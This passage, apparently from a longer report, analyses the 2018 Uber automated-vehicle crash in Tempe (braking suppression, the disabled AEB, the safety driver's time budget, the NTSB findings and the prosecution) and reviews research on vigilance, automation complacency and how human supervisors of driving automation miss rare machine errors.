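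If the danger remained after that second, the ADS calculated whether braking within the same limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard just to make the collision less severe.

These rules worked badly together. An emergency began when the car already needed to brake harder than Uber permitted, and another second without braking meant it needed to brake harder still. The car could therefore brake hard after that second only if the hazard had eased, for instance because a pedestrian had walked clear. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though these situations called for the hardest braking.

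Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. AEB delays braking for the same reason, but it can rely on an active driver. Uber used the same approach in a car that the ADS drove while the person only watched.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the ADS recognised the emergency. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed more than a second to reach full permitted force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that if the ADS had started braking immediately, the car would still have hit Herzberg, at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

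The Volvo's brakes could do much better than either. Tempe police measured average deceleration of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², at the site. Braking at that rate from 43.2 mph takes about 21 metres, so the car could just about have stopped in time. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to build up force, it would have hit her at around 10 mph. Even after four seconds of misclassification, immediate full braking could have prevented most of the harm.

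### Why the Volvo's own AEB was off

City Safety was off for different reasons. Its radar operated on the same frequencies as Uber's radars, so each system might have misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if City Safety and the ADS both sent braking commands. Suppressing the ADS's braking and switching off City Safety were separate decisions, although Fortune (2019) described a single automated braking system that Uber had disabled to reduce erratic behaviour.

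Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done. It ran 20 simulations with different walking speeds and angles for Herzberg, who moved in a straight line at a constant pace in each. The car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Without any driver input, it avoided the collision in 17 simulations because slowing down gave Herzberg time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

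The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is generous for detecting a person in dark clothing at night. The results also don't fit well with the NTSB's description of City Safety, which could respond to pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The Volvo was doing about 43.6 mph when the simulated braking began, so a 28 mph reduction would leave it at nearly 16 mph, whereas the simulation had it slowing to less than 10 mph.

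Volvo also had a commercial interest in defending its product. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would very probably have made the crash less severe, but 17 out of 20 is too precise to treat as Herzberg's chance of escaping.

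The warning might have helped by itself. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who looked up at the sound and took 1.5 seconds to start braking at 0.92 g would have hit the pedestrian at about 19 mph, with less than a quarter of the kinetic energy of the actual impact.

### The test driver's time budget

The ADS first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away and coming out of a gentle curve under a motorway bridge. Drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lanes. The NTSB therefore also measured time from when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. By then, Herzberg had just entered the lane to the car's left, well within the area an attentive driver scans.

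The time budget is how long the driver can wait from that point and still stop before reaching Herzberg:

time budget = (distance − v² ÷ 2a) ÷ v

At 44.8 mph, or 20 m/s, and a deceleration of 0.92 g, the car needs about 22 metres to stop. It was 74 metres away, so it could travel 52 metres, which takes about 2.6 seconds, before it had to start braking.

The NTSB put the time budget at 1.9 seconds. It does not show how it got this figure, but it seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time, which it calculated as 2.1 seconds, from 3.9 seconds. That gives 1.8 seconds, close to the published figure. For the moment of first detection, subtracting 2.1 from 5.6 seconds gives 3.5 seconds, exactly the figure the board published.

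A braking car takes longer to reach the same spot because it slows down on the way, so the driver can start braking later than subtracting the times implies. In the roughly 2.2 seconds the car needs to stop, it covers only as much road as it would in 1.1 seconds at full speed. This gives the driver about 1.1 seconds more than the subtraction, which assumes the car had to be at rest by the moment it actually hit Herzberg. The gain is slightly smaller in practice because the car slowed for its turn during the 3.9 seconds. At a steady 44.8 mph it would have covered the 243 feet in 3.7 seconds, so the driver had 3.7 minus 1.1, or 2.6, seconds to start braking.

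| Clock starts | Distance | NTSB's budget | Budget calculated by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS first detects Herzberg | 350 ft | 3.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Car reaches the straight | 243 ft | 1.9 s | 2.6 s |

The distance calculation leaves out the time brakes need to reach full force. If that takes 0.3 seconds, the time available shrinks by about 0.15 seconds.

In that time, the driver has to notice a person at night, realise that she is walking into the car's path, decide that the ADS is not going to react, and brake. If the response takes 1.5 seconds, as in the earlier examples, the driver has 1.1 seconds to notice and decide according to the distance calculation, or 0.4 seconds according to the NTSB's figure. A driver who started braking a quarter of a second too late would reach Herzberg at about 21 mph, or at about 30 mph if half a second late.

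Vasquez had far less time than this. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after impact, roughly 1.7 seconds after looking up.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Marc Green, a human factors writer and expert witness, disagrees. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that many or most normal drivers would have hit Herzberg because the light was poor, her clothes and bicycle were dark, and nobody expects a person to walk into the path of a car there. In a Tempe police test, an officer at the wheel could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet. The test shows that a driver could have seen her, but because the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for someone, it doesn't show how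 soon a surprised driver would have seen her.

By this arithmetic, a driver who noticed Herzberg within a second of reaching the straight could have stopped, and one who noticed her slightly later would have hit her at a lower speed. Green's further claim that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome is hard to accept, because Herzberg was in view, under street lights, for more than five seconds, and even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

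### From two people in the car to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and recorded anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It said a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. Vasquez had started her training in the passenger seat and began driving alone on 25 October.

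The second person in Uber's test cars probably improved safety less than a simple calculation suggests. If two people each miss one hazard in ten and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same hazard only once in a hundred. But their lapses will often coincide, since they sit in the same car on the same quiet road and may be talking to each other. Uber's second person also spent part of the time looking at a laptop, and the company had not asked that person to be a second lookout.

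The passenger's presence may have mattered more. The NTSB described the second person as a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities and another chance to spot danger. A driver is unlikely to stream a television programme for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat. Uber also encouraged its test drivers to report colleagues who broke the rules, but this stopped working well once they drove alone. Uber could have checked the cabin video instead but rarely did.

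Nobody has published a comparison of Uber's crash rates before and after the change, so the case against the change rests on judgment. But according to Green, one of Uber's engineers had already raised concerns a few days before the crash, and a whistleblower at the company told a Tempe detective that Uber had set Vasquez up for failure.

### The NTSB's finding on cause

In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its test drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired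 by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

The evidence that Vasquez was not watching the road is strong. Her video-service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Cabin video shows her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road.

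Accounts differ on what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but according to its log she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes. Green reports that she said she was contacting Uber's base through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The Independent printed an account in which the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The spot where the NTSB believes she had placed that phone was outside the cabin camera's view. If she was reading work messages, Uber bears more of the responsibility, but in either case she was not watching the road.

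Uber's testing division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the governor's order required only that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct its movement if necessary. A state committee set up to oversee self-driving cars met twice, according to IEEE Spectrum, and one of its members told investigators that the committee saw many other states' laws as stifling innovation. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and include in their applications a plan for dealing with inattentive test drivers.

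### The dispute over blame

Green accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but not its conclusion. Both agree that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and that Uber gave Vasquez that task, left her alone with it and hardly checked on her. Green argues that if inattention is the normal result of such an arrangement, then the arrangement caused the crash, and Vasquez's inattention was one of its effects. Uber had far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the death than she had in the last few seconds.

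Green also finds the NTSB's use of "probable cause" inconsistent. Accident investigators have traditionally called the last thing that went wrong the probable cause and everything earlier a contributing factor. By that standard, Herzberg's decision to cross and the ADS's failure to brake qualify as much as Vasquez's inattention does. Green objects that the formal statement of cause omits the ADS's failure. It does, although the NTSB's findings criticise the software at length.

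He also considers "automation complacency" circular, because investigators infer complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. In his view, the term adds nothing to the observable fact that Vasquez had completed 72 laps without trouble. The objection has some force against a diagnosis made from one accident, but less against experiments like those in the next section, which measure how often people check a machine before any accident happens.

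According to its regulations, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Green predicts that most readers will treat the board's finding of probable cause as a verdict anyway. News coverage partly supports this. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that the board had found Vasquez's failure to be the "main cause" of the crash.

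The case for holding Vasquez responsible starts with her job. Uber was paying her to watch the road, had trained her to do it and had banned phones at the wheel. She put her phone in the console while the car was still parked in Uber's garage, before the monotony of that evening's drive could have affected her. Long monitoring explains why a mind wanders or a glance at the mirror lasts too long. It explains less well a show that streamed throughout the trip, since people who cannot stay alert for hours can still leave a phone in a bag.

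Uber's procedures told the operator to monitor the system herself. But Green's defence of her also depends partly on the claim that she could expect a timely request to take over, as the user of a Level 3 car can.

In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg asked why anyone would watch a phone at the wheel, and answered that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times successfully. (Green attributes this passage to the report itself, and points out that the crash happened on the 73rd trip.) Landsberg still described the crash as predictable and avoidable, and listed failings by Vasquez, Herzberg, Uber and the federal regulator.

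Vasquez could have obeyed Uber's ban on phones, but Uber had built a test programme in which one driver breaking that rule was enough to kill someone. Uber had 254 test drivers in Tempe. Even if only one in a hundred ignored the ban, that would be two or three people, and the company had already caught 18 drivers across its operations doing so. Holding Vasquez responsible may deter other test drivers, but it does not give a company a second safeguard if one of them breaks the rule anyway.

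### The prosecution

The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez. KQED reported that prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and according to Fortune she asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

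Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which KTNV described as a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. In *Demand For Dismissal* (2022), her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the county to drop the case. Under a plea agreement, she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. She also had to pay restitution, including to insurance companies, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

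Both sides argued again at the hearing about who was to blame. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, NHPR reported. The sentence was harsher than the defence requested but lighter than a homicide conviction would have brought. Because the case never went to trial, no jury decided whether an attentive driver would have avoided Herzberg or how much of the responsibility was Uber's.

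### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Before it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it changed the ADS. The system now kept an object's recorded movement when the classification changed, and it accounted for the possibility that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and had the ADS brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision it could not prevent. It also let braking build up four times as fast.

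Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which prevented the collision in the simulation. The result is encouraging but not surprising, since Uber's engineers had written the new software with this crash in mind. A test on hazards they had not studied would be more informative.

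City Safety now stayed on while the ADS drove. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system's braking command should take priority. Within nine months, Uber had solved the two problems that had kept City Safety off. If it had solved them before testing at 45 mph on a road where people crossed, City Safety would have been on as a backup when Vasquez looked away.

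Uber also went back to two people per car. The person in the passenger seat took over recording events so that the driver could concentrate on the road. That person was also explicitly assigned to act as a second lookout, which had not been part of the old role. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

By the time of the NTSB's report, Uber had moved to much less demanding tests, driving only on a one-mile loop near its headquarters at no more than 25 mph. It told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it stopped suppressing the brakes. At 25 mph, though, a car needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so the ADS can wait until a hazard is much closer before determining whether it is real. The result does not show that Uber could have safely removed the suppression at the speed its car was going when it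 hit Herzberg.

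## Why people miss rare machine errors

Rafaela Vasquez had supervised Uber's car around the Tempe loop 72 times without an accident, and on the 73rd lap she was looking down. By then, psychologists had spent 70 years studying people who watch for rare events. They distinguish the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, from automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. A radar operator can suffer from the vigilance decrement without any automation to rely on, and a driver can be complacent from the first minute of a trip, even when well rested.

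### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on British anti-submarine patrols missed more contacts as their watches went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He described his experiments in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers sat for two hours in front of a blank clock face with a single pointer, which moved one step every second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps, which happened at irregular intervals 12 times in each half-hour, or about once every 150 movements.

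The volunteers missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last. Most of the decline in detection came early. Eyesight had little to do with it, since anyone paying attention could easily see a double jump.

Mackworth also found that volunteers' performance declined much less when he told them after each signal whether they had caught it. Supervising drivers seldom get such feedback. If the car passes a cyclist too closely while the driver is looking at the radio, the driver never learns of the error.

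Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decline. One view is that too little happens to hold a person's attention. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued instead in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that sustained watching is demanding and wears the watcher out. After many minutes with almost no signals, watchers may also want stronger evidence before they respond. A driver who waits for stronger evidence has less time to brake.

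Half an hour watching Mackworth's clock is not directly comparable to half an hour on a motorway. A driver has more to look at, and some machine errors, such as a sudden swerve, are hard to miss. But Mackworth's volunteers had a signal to detect every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than a good ADS makes a dangerous mistake.

### Steady machines and complacent people

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty volunteers worked on a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch the malfunctions the system missed.

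There were 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute period. For some volunteers the automation was steady, detecting 14 of the 16 in every period or nine in every period. For others it alternated between 14 and nine from one period to the next. Averaged across volunteers, the automation was equally reliable in both groups. Yet volunteers with steady automation caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for those with variable automation. This difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

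In the experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues, volunteers who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly everything, whether the automation was steady or variable. This helps to separate complacency from the vigilance decrement, because removing the other tasks should not have prevented misses caused by time on watch. The volunteers with three tasks seem to have shifted their attention away from the task that appeared to need it least.

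Even the better automation in the experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so the participants who only monitored never went hours without a failure. Their results therefore don't show that a test driver with no other duties will do well.

The experiments also partly answer Marc Green's charge of circularity, because Parasuraman and his colleagues set the machine's reliability themselves, compared groups, and could find an effect without an accident. Moray and Inagaki raised a related objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that is harder to answer. They pointed out that even someone who checks a machine as often as is sensible will miss some failures. An investigator who calls checking "insufficient" therefore has to say how much would have been enough, and accident reports rarely do.

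In everyday use, "complacency" covers almost any lapse. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with users of partial automation, lists under complacency a driver who forgot to nudge the steering wheel because they were "listening to music or on a phone call". The driver may have been complacent, or the call may have been distracting enough to cause a similar lapse in an ordinary car. The cause matters because a rest break may restore a tired watcher but gives a complacent one no new reason to check.

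Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this problem would keep coming back in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short essay about industrial plants that reported no new experiment. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people whatever the designers could not automate, including noticing when the automation goes wrong. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour.

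Bainbridge added that operators lose skills they no longer practise, and that someone who has only been watching a process knows less about its current state than someone who has been running it. Both weaknesses matter most at a takeover, when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. Plant operators often have minutes to work out what is happening, while a driver may have one second.

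Later experiments broadly support her. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013) pooled 18 studies from process control, aviation and similar fields. They found that more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed.

### The joint failure rate

An error becomes dangerous when the machine makes it and the person does not correct it in time. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore hold that a case for the safety of road testing must cover both the failures a company expects and how well its supervisors handle failures of that kind and frequency. The product of the two is the joint failure rate:

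joint failure rate = machine errors per mile × share of those errors that the person misses

"Misses" here includes noticing too late and responding wrongly. The table uses invented numbers for one vehicle at three stages of its development.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Machine errors | Share the person misses | Errors that nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
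| Middle | 1 per 10,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| Late | 1 per 50,000 miles | 30% | 1 per 167,000 miles |

At the middle stage, the machine is ten times better than at the early stage, but the machine and person together are twice as dangerous. By the late stage, the machine is 50 times better than at the early stage, but the pair is only about 1.7 times better. Improving the machine makes the pair safer only if the share of errors the person misses grows by a smaller factor than the machine's error rate falls.

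Koopman and Osyk warn of this pattern, saying that supervisors find it harder to assure safety as the automation matures. Supervisors stay alert when a car errs every few minutes, but not when it errs every few weeks. Nobody has measured the share of errors that supervisors miss at each stage of a real test programme, so the size of the dip in the middle is a guess.

The dip ends if the machine keeps improving, because a supervisor cannot miss more than 100 percent of its errors. In the example, once the machine errs less than once per 100,000 miles, the pair does better than it did at the early stage, even if the supervisor misses every error. During the long stretch before that, the pair can do worse.

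Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who once advised Google's self-driving car project, similarly argues in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that a merely good automated driving system might be worse than either ordinary cruise control or an excellent automated system. Cruise control needs correcting so often that drivers stay alert, and an excellent system hardly needs them.

Templeton also notes that Uber's cars reportedly needed help about every 13 miles, while Google once reported 80,000 miles between interventions. He estimates that human drivers have a police-reported accident about every 500,000 miles. If every missed error caused such an accident, Google's supervisors could miss 16 percent of errors and still match ordinary drivers, but Uber's could miss only one in about 38,000. That assumption is far too harsh, since most missed errors do no damage, and companies count interventions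 differently. Still, a supervisor who is good enough for one company's car may be far from good enough for another's.

### When the machine and the person fail together

The formula is correct whether or not the two failures are independent, as long as the share missed means the share of the machine's actual errors that people miss. People make a mistake when they estimate that share from how often drivers are inattentive in general.

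Suppose that a test driver spends 80 percent of the time on quiet roads, where her attention lapses 12 percent of the time, and 20 percent on busy streets, where it lapses 2 percent of the time. On average it lapses 10 percent of the time. If nine out of ten machine errors happen on the busy streets, she misses only 3 percent of them. If nine out of ten happen on the quiet roads, she misses 11 percent. (These numbers are invented too.)

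Templeton expects the errors of car and driver to be reasonably independent, and sometimes to offset each other, because complicated traffic makes the car more likely to fail but the driver more careful. This is plausible for a crowded junction, but less so for a wide, quiet road at night, like the one where Herzberg died.

Some conditions make the machine and its human supervisor more likely to fail at the same time. Low sun can blind both a camera and a driver, and both have trouble seeing a pedestrian in dark clothes. Lidar and radar reduce this shared risk because they do not need daylight, and Uber's sensors did detect Herzberg in the dark.

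Templeton accepts that drivers become more complacent as the car gets better. This kind of dependence is the hardest to remove because improving the machine makes drivers less attentive. A company that measures how well its test drivers supervise this year's software cannot assume that they will supervise next year's equally well.

### Looking at the hazard and waiting

Inattention is only part of the problem, so a company can't solve it just by making drivers look at the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether watching the road is enough in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, with 106 Volvo Cars employees on a Swedish test track. None of them worked on automation or as test drivers. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h without trouble. The car in front then swerved to reveal an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable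 copy of a car or a full garbage bag.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave 30 drivers brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once. One spent nearly 40 seconds looking at the centre of the steering wheel, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six drivers steered away from the obstacle.

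The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them. All received reminders when they looked away for too long, which largely stopped the long glances. Sixteen had read a manual that stressed their responsibility. The other 60 received training, usually in a classroom some days earlier, that included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. Twenty-one of the 76 (28 percent) still hit the obstacle.

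Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Of the 60 trained drivers, 30 had to follow this rule and nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were free to let go. Groups this small could hide a moderate benefit, but the results show that keeping hands on the wheel is not enough to prevent crashes. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the rule had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before impact.

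Many of the drivers who crashed had been waiting for the car to act. One said they had been about to steer but thought the car would go round the bag. Another explained that the car had been braking properly behind the vehicle in front all along. That was true, but half an hour of following a moving car gave the driver no evidence that the car could detect a bag on the road, which is a different task.

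In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of the same 76 drivers and timed when each one first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some hit the obstacle without ever touching the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. However, they rated their trust after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain to themselves why they had done nothing.

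Drivers in Pipkorn and colleagues' study had little time to decide. The obstacle was about 60 metres away when the car in front pulled out, which gave them 3.1 seconds at 70 km/h. If responding took 1.5 seconds and steering round the obstacle took 0.9, as in the earlier examples, a driver had about 0.7 seconds to work out that the car was not going to act. An alert driver also had some warning, because the obstacle had been visible for a few seconds on an earlier bend.

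Looking away mattered in these crashes, but it cannot account for all of them. The five drivers who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. Among the trained drivers in the third, however, 38 percent of those who crashed glanced away at some point in those five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had shown low attention to the road during the preceding half-hour.

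The experiments had no group that drove manually, so they do not show how many of the 21 would have hit the obstacle anyway. A separate simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, made that kind of comparison. Its drivers started their first avoiding manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision with hands-off Level 2 automation than when driving manually, though automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard.

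### Why waiting seems reasonable

Expectation can delay a driver who sees perfectly well, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a Level 2 car fails to brake for one stopped vehicle in 10,000, and that on 5 percent of its successful approaches it brakes late enough to make the driver wonder. When the driver does begin to wonder, the probability that the car is really failing is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.2 percent

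A driver should brake even if waiting would be right 499 times out of 500, because a needless takeover does almost no harm and a crash at speed may kill someone. The earlier rule for when AEB should brake gives the same answer. If a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless takeover, the driver should brake whenever the chance of a crash is above 0.1 percent, and here it is 0.2 percent.

He learns the opposite from experience. When he takes over early, he almost never sees any sign afterwards that he needed to, and when he waits, the car almost always brakes. Making the car ten times as reliable cuts the probability to 0.02 percent and strengthens the lesson. This may be why half an hour of faultless driving outweighed the training Victor and colleagues had given, although their experiment did not test this explanation directly.

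Their second experiment also suggests that one failure does not correct the expectation for long. Fifteen minutes before the bag appeared, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Five of the 16 later hit the bag. Drivers may learn from a drift that the car steers badly without concluding that it will not avoid a bag.

### Drivers who know that a failure is coming

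In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures at Level 2 in a driving simulator with 24 people aged 23 to 36. The participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane rural road. They could steer but not change their speed, which was fixed at 50 km/h. On each of eight automated drives, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

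The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough, and then gave way completely. Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner under shared control and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist.

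Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues measured it. Under shared control, they measured until the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, and under traded control, until the driver took over the steering. The result for time to collision does not depend on that choice and shows a smaller effect in the same direction. It is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that a person who has been operating a process is better placed to correct it than one who has only been watching.

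Drivers who reacted later also tended to say that they had more control over the car. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that a late, forceful correction may feel more like being in control than an early, gentle one. If so, drivers are poor judges of how well they are supervising, but one result from 24 people is weak evidence for that.

The experiment tested frequent errors, not rare ones. A failure occurred on every automated drive, about once every 100 seconds, and the researchers had told participants that the automation might cause collisions. These conditions removed most of the complacency and surprise that make real failures dangerous. The advantage of shared control may be larger or smaller for an owner who has gone months without a failure.

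### Road studies that found attentive drivers

The best-known evidence that drivers can stay alert while using driver assistance comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who put cameras in people's own cars. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues analysed 323,384 miles of driving by Tesla owners, 112,427 of them with Autopilot on. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, including many when the driver took over because the situation had become difficult. They concluded that the drivers generally stayed alert enough to notice trouble and take over in time.

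This seriously challenges a simple reading of the laboratory work. Mackworth's volunteers had a dull task and no personal stake in it. A Tesla owner may be injured if he misses a problem, and he chooses when to use the system. The drivers also had plenty of practice, because difficult situations came up about every nine miles on Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues suggested that such frequent trouble may have kept the drivers vigilant.

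If that is the reason, the result applies to the early stage in the joint failure table, when the machine needs help often and the person misses few errors. It is much weaker evidence about a system that needs help every 50,000 miles. At the table's late-stage rates, the system would make about 2.2 dangerous errors in 112,427 miles, and the drivers would miss 0.7 of them on average. A study of this size would therefore have about a 50 percent chance of recording no misses, even if drivers were missing 30 percent of dangerous errors.

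The owners may also have been more interested in Autopilot's limits than later buyers, because they had agreed to cameras in their cars and bought Teslas when Autopilot was new. The analysis centres on occasions when Autopilot was switched off, so it may have missed errors that drivers didn't notice and that caused no harm.

Other results from the MIT programme are less reassuring. In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (2021), Morando and colleagues found that drivers looked less at the road and more at places unrelated to driving before they switched Autopilot off than after. The two findings are compatible because a driver can glance away more often and still catch errors that come every few miles, while being less ready for one that leaves two seconds to react.

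### Thousands of takeovers on film

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled a much larger collection of takeovers, made up of 16,446 twenty-second clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The clips come from cars fitted with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can also record what a car's factory system is doing. The factory system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips. Wang and Zhou excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at signals, along with unclear cases, and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

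In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, so this figure mostly reflects the system switching off when the driver touches the brake. Still, these drivers noticed something and acted on it.

Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Across takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

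That sounds like evidence of late reactions, but much of it follows from the geometry. Time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + (gap × relative deceleration) ÷ (closing speed)²

where relative deceleration is how quickly the difference in speed is shrinking. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, time to collision is three seconds, and it keeps falling until relative deceleration passes 3.3 m/s². A driver who brakes in good time but gently at first will therefore see it fall for a moment. Only the cases with very little time left clearly suggest trouble. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and classed 323 as rapid approaches to a vehicle ahead, and in 40 percent of those, time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover.

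They also asked what prompts a driver to step in. They fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to predict how a person would have handled the moments before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining gap, than the model predicted. This comparison only slightly improved predictions of takeovers, but the pattern suggests many supervisors notice when the car brakes later than a person would. The Volvo drivers who trusted their car to deal with the bag either made no such comparison or did not act on it.

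People who add recording hardware to their own cars and share the data are unlikely to be typical owners, so the clips may make drivers seem better at supervising than they generally are. More importantly, every clip contains a takeover, so errors that no one corrected are missing. The collection can show how drivers act once they decide to intervene, but not what share of errors they miss. To measure that share, researchers would have to search continuous recordings for machine errors without using the driver's response to find them.

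## Choosing and preparing the supervisor

The drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track were Volvo employees who had taken a short course at most. A company that tests automated driving systems can be stricter, rejecting some applicants, training the rest for weeks, and taking drivers off the road if their performance declines. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's voluntary 2019 guidelines describe in detail how to do this.

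### From application to first shift

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's practice describes screening much like what a delivery firm might use for its drivers. An applicant needs three years' driving experience, a licence for the class of vehicle, and three years without a serious offence such as drink-driving, street racing or excessive speeding. The company also checks for criminal convictions, tests for five kinds of drug and assesses the applicant's driving.

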